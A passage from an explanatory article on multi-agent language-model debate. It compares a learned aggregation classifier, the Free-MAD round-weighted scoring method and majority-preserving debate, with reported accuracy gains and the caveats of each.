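| Always choose correctly | 175 | 0 | +10.0 |

GPT-4o corrected more errors than any other realistic rule, but it overturned even more right answers. He et al. attribute this to blind spots that GPT-4o shares with the debaters. GPT-4o also supplied eight of the features in their own classifier, so the two aren't fully independent, but the classifier still gained 1.4 points without those features.

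The gain of 1.7 points is probably a little too high, because He and colleagues chose a separate cut-off for each benchmark using the same predictions they then scored. The best single cut-off for all six benchmarks gave a gain of 1.1 points, but they also chose that one after seeing the results.

The classifier worked best on school maths, where it corrected 11 of 16 wrong majorities without overturning a right one. On everyday knowledge, the lone model was right in 47% of splits, but the classifier corrected only three votes and wrongly overturned two. Signs of a good argument seem most useful where an argument can show that an answer is right.

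A third approach, *Free-MAD* (Cui, Fu and colleagues, 2025), scores the answers from every round, not only the last. An answer gains points when a model first gives it, keeps it or switches to it, and loses points when a model abandons it. Later rounds count for less, because by then the models have had more time to influence one another. Cui and colleagues report that the method was more accurate than existing debate methods on eight benchmarks, with only one round of debate.

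This scoring could recover a right answer that had strong early support, but it wouldn't do so in the time-zone example. With equal weights and the second round counting half as much as the first, Russia would finish with 3.5 points and France with 0.5. The scoring counts the strong model's switch as evidence against France, even though the switch was the mistake.

The method therefore depends on models changing their answers only for good reasons. One version instructs them to look for flaws in their peers' reasoning and to change only if their own answer is clearly wrong. Earlier experiments showed that such instructions can also make models reject good corrections. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that the instructions can make models too stubborn on simpler tasks, and they offer a second version without them.

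Choi and colleagues had some success with the opposite approach, which keeps the debate closer to the majority. In one version, any debater that agreed with the previous round's majority kept its answer. This raised the average accuracy of five Qwen2.5-7B copies over seven benchmarks from 73.3% to 76.3% after two rounds. That was no better than taking the first vote and skipping the debate, which scored 76.9%. The method works because the majority is usually more accurate than an individual model, but it would also preserve a shared mistake.
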